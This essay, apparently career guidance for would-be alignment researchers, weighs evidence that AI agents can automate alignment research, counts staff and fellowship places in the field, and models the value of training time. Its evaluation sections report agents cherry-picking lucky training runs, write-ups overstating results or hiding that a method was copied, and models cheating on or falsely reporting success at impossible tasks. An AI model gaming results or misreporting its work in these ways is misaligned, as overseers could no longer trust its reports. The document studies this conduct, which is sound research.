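Agents might not need people to supply variety. In two extra August runs, agents could use a method only if another model rated it novel enough. For sycophancy, the winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas, and its safety score was at least as good. In the audits, the novel methods did much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy.

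The studies suggest that agents need little help choosing a method once they have a good score to aim for. They can't show whether agents need people to choose the problem, because people chose it in every run. People also picked the benchmarks, set the rules and decided what counted as cheating, and even the agents that weren't given a human proposal read human papers first. A better test would start from a vague complaint, such as that a model tells users what they want to hear. Some agents would get benchmarks made by people, others would make their own, and a third party would score all the results on hidden tests.

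### Research with a higher bar

Having a score doesn't guarantee success. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that also had a clear measure but was more demanding. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new way of training a language model. Epoch compared their results with SDPO, a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

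On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement, although its write-up implied one. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the lucky ones. This trick also accounted for most of the cheating in August. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

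Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, couldn't match SDPO even though they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra came closest by rebuilding part of SDPO, which it didn't mention in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Coming up with the idea was therefore only part of the difficulty.

The agents in Anthropic's studies had an easier target. They had to beat a week of tuning or an untested proposal, whereas Epoch's had to match a finished, publishable method. This could explain much of the difference between the results, even if the agents were equally good at research. Epoch has also tried only one such problem.

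### Research that experts have to judge

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used no automatic score. They gave agents the central questions of two research papers that weren't yet public, then asked authors from each paper to review the results as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, a topic close to alignment. The other was about detecting when a model receives data unlike its training data.

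Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus money for experiments. The authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, except for one bug in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the ones the human authors had started with.

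The agents' judgement was much weaker. The one studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. It used hand-picked traits and spent just over a third of its budget for model use. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in similar ways.

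Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in these projects. The agents started with bold claims and dropped them when the evidence was poor. One possible reason is that they had no automatic score to maximise, although a handful of runs is too few to establish that.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the low scores and the repeat run make it unlikely that reviewer bias explains the whole result.

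Companies have released more capable models since these tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by the evaluation group METR in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the newest, on tasks from Epoch's own work, but none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

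### Which kinds of research AI is taking over

These results provide a check on the forecasts David Africa made in March for four kinds of alignment research. Africa also reviewed the personas paper for Kirgis and colleagues, so the evidence in the table isn't entirely independent of him.

| Kind of work | Later evidence | The forecast so far |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a clear specification | Agents did nearly all the engineering for Kirgis and colleagues, but models that knew about SDPO couldn't match it | Mostly right, with about three months left |
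| Open-ended technical work | Agents found useful training methods when they had a score, but wrote two rejected papers when they didn't | Ahead of schedule, but only on scored problems |
| Making a vague concern precise | The personas agent used a measure that its reviewer called weak and possibly circular | No sign of the leap that Africa ruled out |
| Judging directions | Agents abandoned promising hypotheses after small experiments | No direct test, but consistent so far |

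The first row is the most secure. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that the company's 81-page report on its models doesn't mention this. SDPO is the main evidence against the forecast, because Africa's first example of this kind of work was implementing a method from a paper.

Africa's note also lists five properties that make a task easy to automate: the work takes little effort to check, the specification is clear, feedback is fast, training data is plentiful, and few separate fields have to be combined. These properties predict the results better than the four categories do. Fixing sycophancy in a small model has nearly all of them, since each experiment takes about half an hour, a benchmark measures success, and there are many papers to learn from. The personas question had no agreed measure,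 and a good answer took its human authors months. Both projects involve open-ended technical work, but a newcomer should expect AI to take over the sycophancy work much sooner.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major breakthroughs, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. If that is right, it puts the last row in doubt, because AI is taking over some judgement faster than Africa expected. But the percentage counts all decisions equally. A person who makes one decision in twenty might still choose which problem to work on, while Claude decides which experiment to run next.

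### When nobody can score the result reliably

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between tasks that lack clear rules and tasks that people judge badly. Most people can't write down exactly what makes something a bus, but they can reliably recognise one in a photograph, so they can supervise an AI that does the same. But they can't reliably judge what a safety experiment on today's models implies about a much more capable system. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks hard to supervise and consider alignment research full of them.

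Chen and colleagues chose their ten faults partly to avoid this problem. In their study, the winning method was the one with the best benchmark results, so a persuasive but mistaken argument couldn't change the outcome. But people still had to judge whether the benchmarks measured deception or sycophancy well. If a set of benchmarks misses one form of deception, an agent can try 150 methods and pick a winner that doesn't reduce that form.

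Wen and colleagues think designing such measures is becoming the main bottleneck in alignment research. Companies will be tempted to have AI design them too. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI-made measures are more likely to contain flaws that people overlook, and that each flaw would affect all the research that relies on the measure.

In tests with impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. The testers knew these reports were false because they had made the tasks impossible. Someone supervising a new alignment project won't know beforehand whether the result an agent reports is achievable.

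Slow experiments are another difficulty. The August agents could try about 150 methods per fault because each took half an hour to train. If a fault appeared only after a model had worked for two days, five agents would make about five attempts in the same 48 hours. Chen and colleagues worry that such delays will make alignment improve more slowly than general ability, where feedback is easier to get.

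Newcomers could build tests for faults that don't have any yet. Chen and colleagues suggest turning a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a realistic evaluation that a model can't easily recognise as one. Another project could follow up on the work by Kirgis and colleagues, in which the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, while an outside AI tool recommended accepting early ones. Both papers were bad, so the agents' reviewer may have judged them well, or it may reject everything. To find out, someone could give both reviewers a mixture of sound papers and papers with serious planted errors, and count how often each can tell which is which.

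## How many researchers the field has, and whom it hires

How much a new researcher adds depends partly on how many people already work in the field. Alignment is still tiny compared with the rest of AI, but far more people publish on it than did three years ago. Employers say they can't find enough researchers, yet many training programmes reject more than 90% of applicants.

### Counting staff

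*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts technical AI safety staff at about 600 full-time equivalents in September 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. Policy, governance and advocacy had another 500, up from 100. Technical AI safety is broader than alignment because it also includes AI security and tests for dangerous abilities.

The author searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn and recent publications. The final staff number for each organisation was an intuitive guess. The list has 68 active technical organisations with 620 staff in total, and the best-fitting curve grows by 21% a year.

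That growth rate is less certain than the total. The curve is drawn as if every organisation had always had its present number of staff, so Google DeepMind counts as 30 safety researchers in every year since 2010. One reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI, where the curve shows about 50. Overcounting staff in the early years makes growth look too slow. Comparing the 2022 and 2025 totals gives growth of 26% a year, but part of that increase comes from organisations that the 2022 count missed.

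The 2025 total is probably too low, mainly because it includes few people at the big AI companies. It lists 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, or 85 in all. The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) made a separate rough estimate of the companies' safety staff in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, the estimate was about 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI.

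Replacing 85 with 373 would raise the technical total to about 900. But Mentat points out that the estimate has no clear definition of safety work. OpenAI's 200 may include many people who work to stop customers misusing its products, which is useful but not alignment research.

The list also misses people at universities. It counts 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a member of the center put its technical staff at about 18 and noticed that many Chinese groups were missing. Academics who work on safety without calling themselves safety researchers don't appear at all. However, the list includes the organisation Apart Research twice, which inflates the count. Another reader saw that the author had kept raising the figures for past years, and suggested that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher than the count. Some of those revisions came from the new assumption about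 past staff, so they are weaker evidence of an undercount than they seem.

There doesn't seem to be a good newer count. In April 2026, Zurek collected everything she could find on hiring in the field for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), and listed a reliable headcount among the things somebody should publish. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Spending at Scale* (2026) gives 2,000 to 3,500 safety researchers for 2025, but the wiki's automated check found only partial support for this range. The source cited for it gives a few thousand people working on major AI risks of all kinds. About 1,000 technical staff is a fair guess for 2025, but it could easily be wrong by several hundred.

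Whether 1,000 is a lot depends on the comparison. One reader of the 2025 count estimated that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If so, safety staff have become a smaller share of AI researchers even though their number doubled. The count's author, however, thought that a few thousand focused people could solve a major technical problem. The author's example was the Human Genome Project, which had around 3,000 researchers according to ChatGPT. Another reader replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

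### Counting papers

In July 2026 a small team published a measure that doesn't depend on where people work. They used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. It classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety papers.

| Year | Safety's share of accepted papers | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
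|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Safety papers increased about 20-fold between 2022 and 2026, while the staff of safety organisations roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025. Most of the new papers must therefore come from people not included in the staff count. The team checked this by searching the papers for the names of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found such a connection in five of the nine safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 papers they could retrieve from 2026. They think they missed about a tenth of the connections, which would hardly change the result.

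These outside researchers make alignment less neglected than a list of safety organisations suggests, but how much less depends on how useful their papers are. If an outside paper helps as much as one from the dedicated organisations, the total is more than six times what those organisations produce (954 papers instead of 150). If the same ratio held for all the work done by the deadline, the 1/*x* rule would cut the value of one more unit of work to about a sixth. If an outside paper helps only a fifth as much, the total is about double theirs, and one more unit keeps about half its value.

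Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. The classification doesn't score papers on their relevance to catastrophic risk, because the team found that language models judge this badly and that people disagree about it. A paper on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model) may count as safety research but have little to do with an AI that deceives its developers.

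Some topics are also much more crowded than others:

| Topic | Safety papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Alignment training | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 55 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model could do) | 9 |
| Model organisms (models with a deliberately planted fault) | 5 |

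Interpretability is the largest topic, with 28% of the safety papers but only 1.2% of all the papers, which fits Neel Nanda's remark that 99% of machine learning researchers neglect it. If its share of safety papers was still 28% in 2026, it made up about 2.3% of all that year's papers. There are 657 papers on interpretability and 9 on control, but the gap in effort is smaller because control researchers often publish reports and blog posts instead of conference papers. Someone choosing between the two topics on paper counts alone would overestimate how much more control needs people.

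Alignment as a whole could fairly be called neglected in 2019, but in 2026 the word better fits particular problems, especially those that matter mainly for systems more capable than today's. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, describe their safety team at Google DeepMind as unusual in working on such systems, and think it plausible that much of the team's recent work would not have been done by anyone else. They had a reason to stress this in a job advert, but the small number of papers on scheming also suggests that these problems are neglected.

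### Why employers lack researchers while juniors lack posts

The evaluation group METR had 35 staff in August 2026 and wanted to be several times larger. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but couldn't find the people, even with salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). The 2025 headcount listed 31 people at METR, so on these figures it had added about four in a year.

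Most of the explanation comes from 23 interviews that John Teichman of MATS held with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Organisations are short of senior people who can supervise others. A nonprofit whose four senior researchers can each supervise three juniors well has room for 12 juniors. A grant large enough to pay 30 doesn't change that, because a thirteenth would take time away from the other 12. If the nonprofit hires a fifth senior researcher, it can take three more juniors, but if that researcher comes from another safety organisation, that organisation can take three fewer.

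Because senior staff have little time to spare, employers hire only people who need very little supervision, and they become more afraid of making a bad hire. They most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a safety researcher they know. Ordinary academic references count for little because, as one interviewee complained, every professor calls their students brilliant. Fellowships help because an employer can see how someone works over several months, but some interviewees thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close guidance.

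Internal headcount limits also stopped some large organisations from hiring, even though they had senior people with time to supervise. At AI companies, safety researchers try out new methods, while safety engineers build those methods into products without making the model worse at something else. MATS found that companies fill the engineering jobs mostly from their own staff, who already know the systems, so outsiders mainly compete for the research jobs.

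The field also has enough people willing to mentor for a few months. MATS accepted everyone who offered to mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% of those who offered for its winter 2026 programme. But advising a fellow for 12 weeks is a much smaller commitment than managing a permanent employee, and MATS can choose the mentors it thinks best.

Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders of AI safety organisations in 2025. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Barnes (2025) reports that employers struggled most to find good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Several respondents thought that talent or one to three years of relevant experience, plus a short course or fellowship, could be enough for many jobs, but not for technical research, which most newcomers want to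 do.

BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* helps reconcile the two surveys. Hiring managers told BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, that they wanted people who could lead a project on their own and who cared about the risks of AI. They didn't require years in AI safety, which few people have, from candidates who had done excellent work elsewhere. "Senior" in these surveys often means able to work independently, which some people learn to do faster than others.

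Many of the people the field lacks aren't researchers. Zurek found that research managers were especially scarce, although a good one doesn't have to be a great researcher. She also cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants. They hand out hundreds of millions of dollars a year but leave promising projects unfunded because they have no time to assess them.

Cybersecurity shows a similar pattern on a much larger scale. In the G7 countries, postings for senior roles grew by 65% while postings for junior roles grew by 5.9%, according to SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026). Hands-on experience with AI agents was the skill employers found hardest to get in junior candidates. AI's effect on technical work in general may therefore explain the difficulty facing junior alignment researchers as much as anything specific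 to their field does.

### Thousands of trainees

Because employers rely on fellowships, much of the competition has moved there. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows the people who applied for summer 2026:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Could apply to particular mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
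| Reached a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Made at least one mentor's ranking | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Mentors also ranked 63 people who were put on the waiting list, half the number who received offers. MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, so the steep fall seems to be over. One reason may be that programmes have expanded along with interest. Pivotal, another fellowship, grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. Still, many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to Zurek, and many take fewer people than they have room for.

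Selection this strict must lose some good researchers, because applications predict performance poorly. MATS (2026) compared what it knew about past applicants with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The application explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. A timed coding test predicted admission but not mentor ratings. MATS has ratings only for the people it admitted, who resemble one another more than applicants do, which makes any predictor look weaker than it is. The test's failure to predict ratings in three cohorts is still a good reason to give it less weight, as the analysis recommends.

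Despite the low acceptance rates, Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026. If about 1,000 people work in technical safety and that number grows by a quarter each year, employers add about 250 posts a year. That leaves at least eight graduates for every new post, not counting posts that open when people leave.

This is hard to reconcile with the success fellowships report. MATS says that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety, and Zurek cites broader alumni data that suggest a similar figure. If 80% of 2,000 fellows did the same in one year, they would outnumber the field's existing technical staff.

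Several things could explain the contradiction. The headcount may be much too low. MATS is better known than most programmes, and its figure comes from earlier, smaller cohorts. Some graduates are also counted twice because they attended more than one programme. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers more than 600 alumni, found 13 who had moved directly between MATS and a programme called SPAR, and 13 more who had moved between two governance fellowships. "Working in AI safety" may also include another fellowship, a short grant or a PhD. If many of the 2026 graduates end up in temporary positions, the 80% could stay roughly true while permanent jobs became much harder to get.

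Organisers have begun to respond by recruiting more experienced people. In November 2026 cleverhack added two new programmes of this kind to its list: the Anthropic Residency, a paid research placement of up to six months for established technical leaders, and M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. If graduates of these programmes stay in the field and learn to supervise, each could make room for several junior researchers.

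### What employers expect to need

MATS sorts researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments on existing agendas, Connectors create new agendas, and Amplifiers manage or support other people's research. At the end of 2025, technical organisations mostly wanted Iterators. But MATS's interviewees expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work, because AI would do more of it. Most of the technical organisations thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years, and demand for Amplifiers was already growing.

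Several interviewees had seen AI widen the gap between experienced and inexperienced engineers. Experienced engineers notice when AI-written code has a bad design and tell the AI what to change. Juniors often accept the code as it is, and somebody has to rewrite it later. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were also much better at engineering than at judgement. Employers who expect this to last will hire people for their judgement and let AI do the rest.

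Google DeepMind's safety team lets candidates use coding agents in every engineering interview, and Farquhar and Shah expect most people who refuse to use them to fail. They care about how much a person can get done with strong agents, and don't require every recruit to be an experienced researcher. Very few applicants reach the last round, but the criteria could favour a junior who directs agents well over someone who has worked for longer without them.

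More demand for Connectors is less certain to produce many jobs. MATS's previous round of interviews, in 2024, found less demand for them because a typical organisation starts with one person who has a new agenda and then hires others to work on it. An organisation that still has one agenda won't need five people to invent new ones. The demand would have to come from new organisations, or from jobs that combine the Connector and Iterator roles. Teichman told a reader that nobody had formally checked the 2024 predictions, but he thought they were right about the direction of change. He also said AI companies now want people closer to an Iterator who can think like a Connector.

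### Audits, embedded evaluators and new money

Governments may create demand that didn't exist when MATS did its interviews. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law requiring large AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster says it was the first American state to do so. A bill in Massachusetts would go further, giving independent auditors access to models before release and the power to question companies. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that there are too few skilled people to staff such a system, and that training more may take longer than many realise.

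AI companies are also giving more outsiders access. In February and March 2026 METR tested a way to assess the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October Anthropic announced that six METR staff now had access similar to that of its own employees. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will assess its work from inside the company.

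These arrangements require a lot of staff. Six evaluators are about a sixth of METR's August workforce of 35, and if all four companies in its pilot wanted six each, METR would need 24. The work also requires independent, trusted researchers, whom other organisations want too. In the short run, audits could make it harder for juniors to find supervisors by taking senior people away from research teams. Audits would create extra junior posts later, once the work is routine enough for experienced people to delegate parts of it.

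Stricter tests before release have a similar effect inside the companies. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra over such tests, and says it now requires a written, evidence-based argument that a model is safe. This requires people to produce the evidence and others to check it for flaws. When a failed test can delay a product, a company also has a commercial reason to hire people who can find out what went wrong.

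Money is less of a constraint than it was, and may soon be even less of one. In spring 2026 a prediction market gave an 84% chance that Anthropic would sell shares to the public by the end of March 2027, which could make many potential donors much richer. Funders have also hired more staff, so they can handle more grants. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) tripled its technical safety team in a year, and Longview Philanthropy went from 4 grantmakers to 10. However, Zurek estimates that well over half of philanthropic funding for AI safety comes from a single foundation, Coefficient Giving, which avoids some kinds of project altogether.

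LinkedIn reported that job postings related to AI safety had risen by 91% in 12 months, according to InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026). This widely quoted figure doesn't separate alignment research from other safety work, and the examples include a child-safety policy strategist at Google and a compliance programme manager at Meta. Postings for alignment research may be growing faster or slower than postings for jobs like these.

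Two trends work in the opposite direction. Automation reduces the number of people needed for a given amount of research, although it could also make more projects worth starting. The field's growth also means more candidates for each post, and more published research that an organisation can use without hiring anyone. For example, an AI company that wants a better way to detect deception may find that an unaffiliated university group has already tested three methods.

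### Three ways hiring could go

The evidence from 2026 best fits growth in senior jobs only. METR has money and work but is hardly growing, new programmes are looking for established people, and hiring in cybersecurity has already followed this pattern. If this continues, salaries for experienced researchers will keep rising while the number of entry-level posts stays flat. If a survey in late 2027 finds that many people who finished fellowships in 2026 are on a second or third one, the field is training people faster than it can employ them. 金融界 also raises the possibility that companies will begin to delay models because nobody is free to evaluate them.

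Prospects for junior researchers could improve once Illinois's requirement takes effect in 2028, because auditing firms will have a steady income and predictable tasks, and can afford to train people as accountancy firms do. Supervision might also become easier if AI checks juniors' code and leaves senior researchers to discuss the ideas. In that case, METR and similar organisations can be expected to double in size within a year or two and recruit directly from fellowships. A rise in total job postings wouldn't be enough to show that juniors' prospects had improved, because the postings could all ask for five years' experience.

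AI could also improve fast enough to reduce demand for researchers of every kind. Companies would then spend their safety budgets on computing power for agents and keep a small group of people to set priorities. Published safety research would keep growing while safety teams stopped hiring for all roles, Connectors as well as Iterators. An early sign would be expert reviewers accepting papers on open-ended questions that agents had investigated alone, the kind of test agents failed in 2026. Even then, audits might protect some jobs, because a law that requires an independent check can also require a person to sign it.

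## What one new researcher's effort is worth

A newcomer has to win one of a limited number of posts, do better work than whoever would otherwise have had it, and finish training while human research still matters. One formula combines these conditions:

value = *p* × (*q* − *r*) × *Y*

Here *p* is the chance of getting a research post, *q* is the newcomer's yearly output in that post, *r* is the output of the person who would otherwise have it, and *Y* is the expected number of useful years.

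Human technical research could lose its value because AI does it better or because the deadline has passed. Suppose there is a constant yearly chance *h* of this happening, and training takes *t* years. Then:

*Y* = exp(−*ht*) / *h*

The top of the fraction is the chance that the research still has value when training ends. Dividing by *h* gives the average number of years that it lasts after that. (Strictly, *h* is a rate. An *h* of 0.2 works out at an 18% chance in any one year.)

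Suppose someone trains for six months and has a one in eight chance of getting a post, roughly the odds if fellowships produce eight graduates for every new job. With *h* at 0.1, they can expect 9.5 useful years if they get in. If whoever would otherwise get the post would do 80% as much, the attempt is worth 1/8 × 0.2 × 9.5, or about 0.24 researcher-years. If the post would otherwise stay empty, the attempt is worth about 1.2 researcher-years.

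In the earlier example of logarithmic returns, with 10,000 researcher-years of total work, 0.24 researcher-years raises the chance of solving alignment by about 1 in 290,000. If failure carried a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people, that work would save about 2,750 lives in expectation. But numbers like this make almost any job connected with AI risk look very important, so they don't help much in choosing between such jobs.

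The person a newcomer replaces is also harder to identify than the formula assumes. A runner-up who loses one alignment job may take another and displace somebody else. If the number of posts is fixed, the field gains the difference between the newcomer and whoever ends up without a post. That person is probably weaker than the runner-up, so comparing only the top two candidates would probably understate what the newcomer adds.

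### Six months of training or five years

Longer training is worthwhile if it raises yearly output enough to make up for the lost years. With *h* at 0.2, someone who trains for six months can expect 4.5 useful years, and someone who trains for five years can expect 1.8, so the longer training has to multiply yearly output by about 2.5. With *h* at 0.05, they can expect 19.5 and 15.6 useful years, and a factor of 1.25 is enough.

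| *h* | Even chance that human research has lost its value after | Factor needed for two years' training | Factor needed for five years' training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14 years | 1.1 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 7 years | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 years | 1.35 | 2.5 |
| 0.35 | 2 years | 1.7 | 4.8 |

Both factors are relative to six months' training.

Ord's forecast for transformative AI corresponds to an *h* of about 0.05. The bottom row is close to the forecast of Anthropic's Jack Clark, who gives a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028 (reported in Qureshi, 2026). Human alignment research might keep some value after automation, so an *h* of 0.35 may be too high even for someone who agrees with Clark.

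The usual five-year route is a PhD. Alex Lawsen, an adviser at 80,000 Hours, made a similar calculation in early 2023 in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 41% chance that AGI was more than six years away and a 9% chance that it had already arrived. Leaving out that 9%, a six-year delay would keep 41/91, or 45%, of a career's value, so it would have to slightly more than double the person's impact to be worthwhile. Lawsen thought a person's fit with a particular PhD could easily matter more than the delay.

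That is convincing when *h* is 0.05, because a good supervisor could easily make a 25% difference to a researcher's output, but less convincing when *h* is 0.2. One commenter objected that shorter timelines should at least raise the personal fit needed to justify a PhD, and the table supports this.

### What changes the break-even point

Many PhD students produce useful research, which the calculation so far leaves out by treating training as pure delay. If a student does half as much each year as they would have done in a job after six months' training, the factor needed after the PhD falls from 2.5 to 1.6 with *h* at 0.2, and from 1.25 to 1.1 with *h* at 0.05. It doesn't fall for a student whose supervisor wants five years of work on an unrelated topic.

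Some skills will also stay useful after the research they were learned for has ended. Someone who has learned to spot a bad experiment may be able to check AI's work after AI has taken over the coding. *h* is lower for that person than for someone who has only learned to run experiments.

Neglectedness has the opposite effect. Under logarithmic returns, research adds most if the deadline is early, and someone still in training would not have contributed by then. If total work grows at a rate of 0.15 for each year that the deadline moves back, the break-even point shifts as if *h* were 0.15 higher. Ord's 0.05 becomes 0.2, and five years of training must multiply output by 2.5 instead of 1.25. With square-root returns, the addition to *h* is half as large and the factor is about 1.75.

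Ord accepts that for work on AI safety, neglectedness can matter more than the risk of finishing too late, which is a serious objection to using Ord's dates to justify a PhD. Lawsen answered a similar objection partly by making Ord's point about nearsightedness, and added that experienced research leads become more useful as the field fills with juniors who need direction.

A constant *h* is also a simplification. Someone who thinks AI is unlikely to take over research before 2030, but likely to do so soon afterwards, would expect to lose little by training until 2030 but a lot by training longer.

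### Planning for a wide range of dates

Nobody knows *h*. In the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people should consider how a plan would do across the whole range of possible dates, rather than pick the date they find most convincing. He also argues against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, since it probably won't until transformative AI arrives.

Long projects often pass this test. Suppose someone's best option, ignoring timelines, takes five to ten years to pay off. Ord guesses that it will still be best about half the time once they account for timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next. The formula gives a similar result. With *h* at 0.05, a project that pays off in ten years has to be 1.6 times as good as one that pays off immediately. Adding 0.15 for neglectedness raises this to about seven times. Some projects meet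 this higher standard, though probably not most.

Ord's examples are impressive. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago, Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. But Ord chose these cases knowing that they had worked, and each took at least a decade. A project that starts now and takes as long would produce results at about Ord's median date.

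Part of Ord's advice is for funders and career advisers, who should look at the whole portfolio of work and make sure that some of it would be useful if AI arrives late. Different people can specialise in early or late arrival, since one person can't prepare equally well for 2028 and 2045. Lawsen doubts that anyone should decide centrally how many people take each route, because individual circumstances matter so much. The two views are compatible if people choose for themselves and advisers tell them which routes are crowded.

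Others who accept a wide range of dates still want most people to focus on the early ones. They argue that early scenarios are more dangerous, and that work aimed at them is usually still useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at later scenarios is less often useful if AI comes early. Like MacAskill and Taylor's comparison, this argument matters most for people who can contribute soon.

In a May 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd roughly estimated that a student might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much after a decade. He concluded that students should usually aim at somewhat later scenarios than established people, who gain less by waiting. With *h* at 0.2, waiting ten years is worthwhile if it multiplies output by more than 7.4, so even Todd's lower figure is enough. With *h* at 0.35, it has to multiply output by 33. However, Todd's example was someone who spends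 ten years rising through government, and a technical researcher may gain less.

### When to stop training new people

*Broad Timelines* lists training promising students among the long-term projects worth considering. Some people think sufficiently short timelines would make such training pointless, even if research done today kept its value. AI could finish a researcher's incomplete agenda, but someone halfway through training has nothing comparable to hand over. If an AI that could safely do alignment research came out tomorrow, there would be little point in running MATS next summer. A few people might still manage large numbers of automated researchers, but companies would probably give those jobs to experienced people.

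This argument assumes that AI can do alignment research safely, which nobody has shown. Short timelines are also a much stronger reason against a PhD than against a short course. If human research has only one more year of value on average (*h* = 1), someone who trains for six months still has a 61% chance of finishing in time, while someone who trains for five years has less than a 1% chance.

Training would be pointless for everyone only if AI research were almost certain to be automated before new researchers could contribute. Clark's forecast leaves a 40% chance that AI research won't be automated by the end of 2028, which would give someone who finishes a programme next year time to contribute. But training also takes experienced researchers' time, and a mentor who expects the next year to be decisive would have to put off urgent work to teach. Mentors might therefore have good reason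 to stop taking beginners even while it still makes sense for beginners to apply.

People also disagree about which development should change a student's plans. One candidate is AI that invents and tests its own ways of controlling other AI systems, which would be a strong reason not to begin years of training in the same work. AI that only designs good benchmarks would be a weaker reason, although it would still take over one of the jobs newcomers could do now.

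### Whether a small chance justifies trying

Some people think newcomers give up on alignment too easily. They argue that careers differ enormously in how much good they do, so people should start with the one where they would do the most good if they turned out to be very good at it. They add that people can't know how good they are until they try, so anyone with a realistic chance of being very good at alignment research should spend a few months on it, and move on only when they have evidence that it doesn't suit them.

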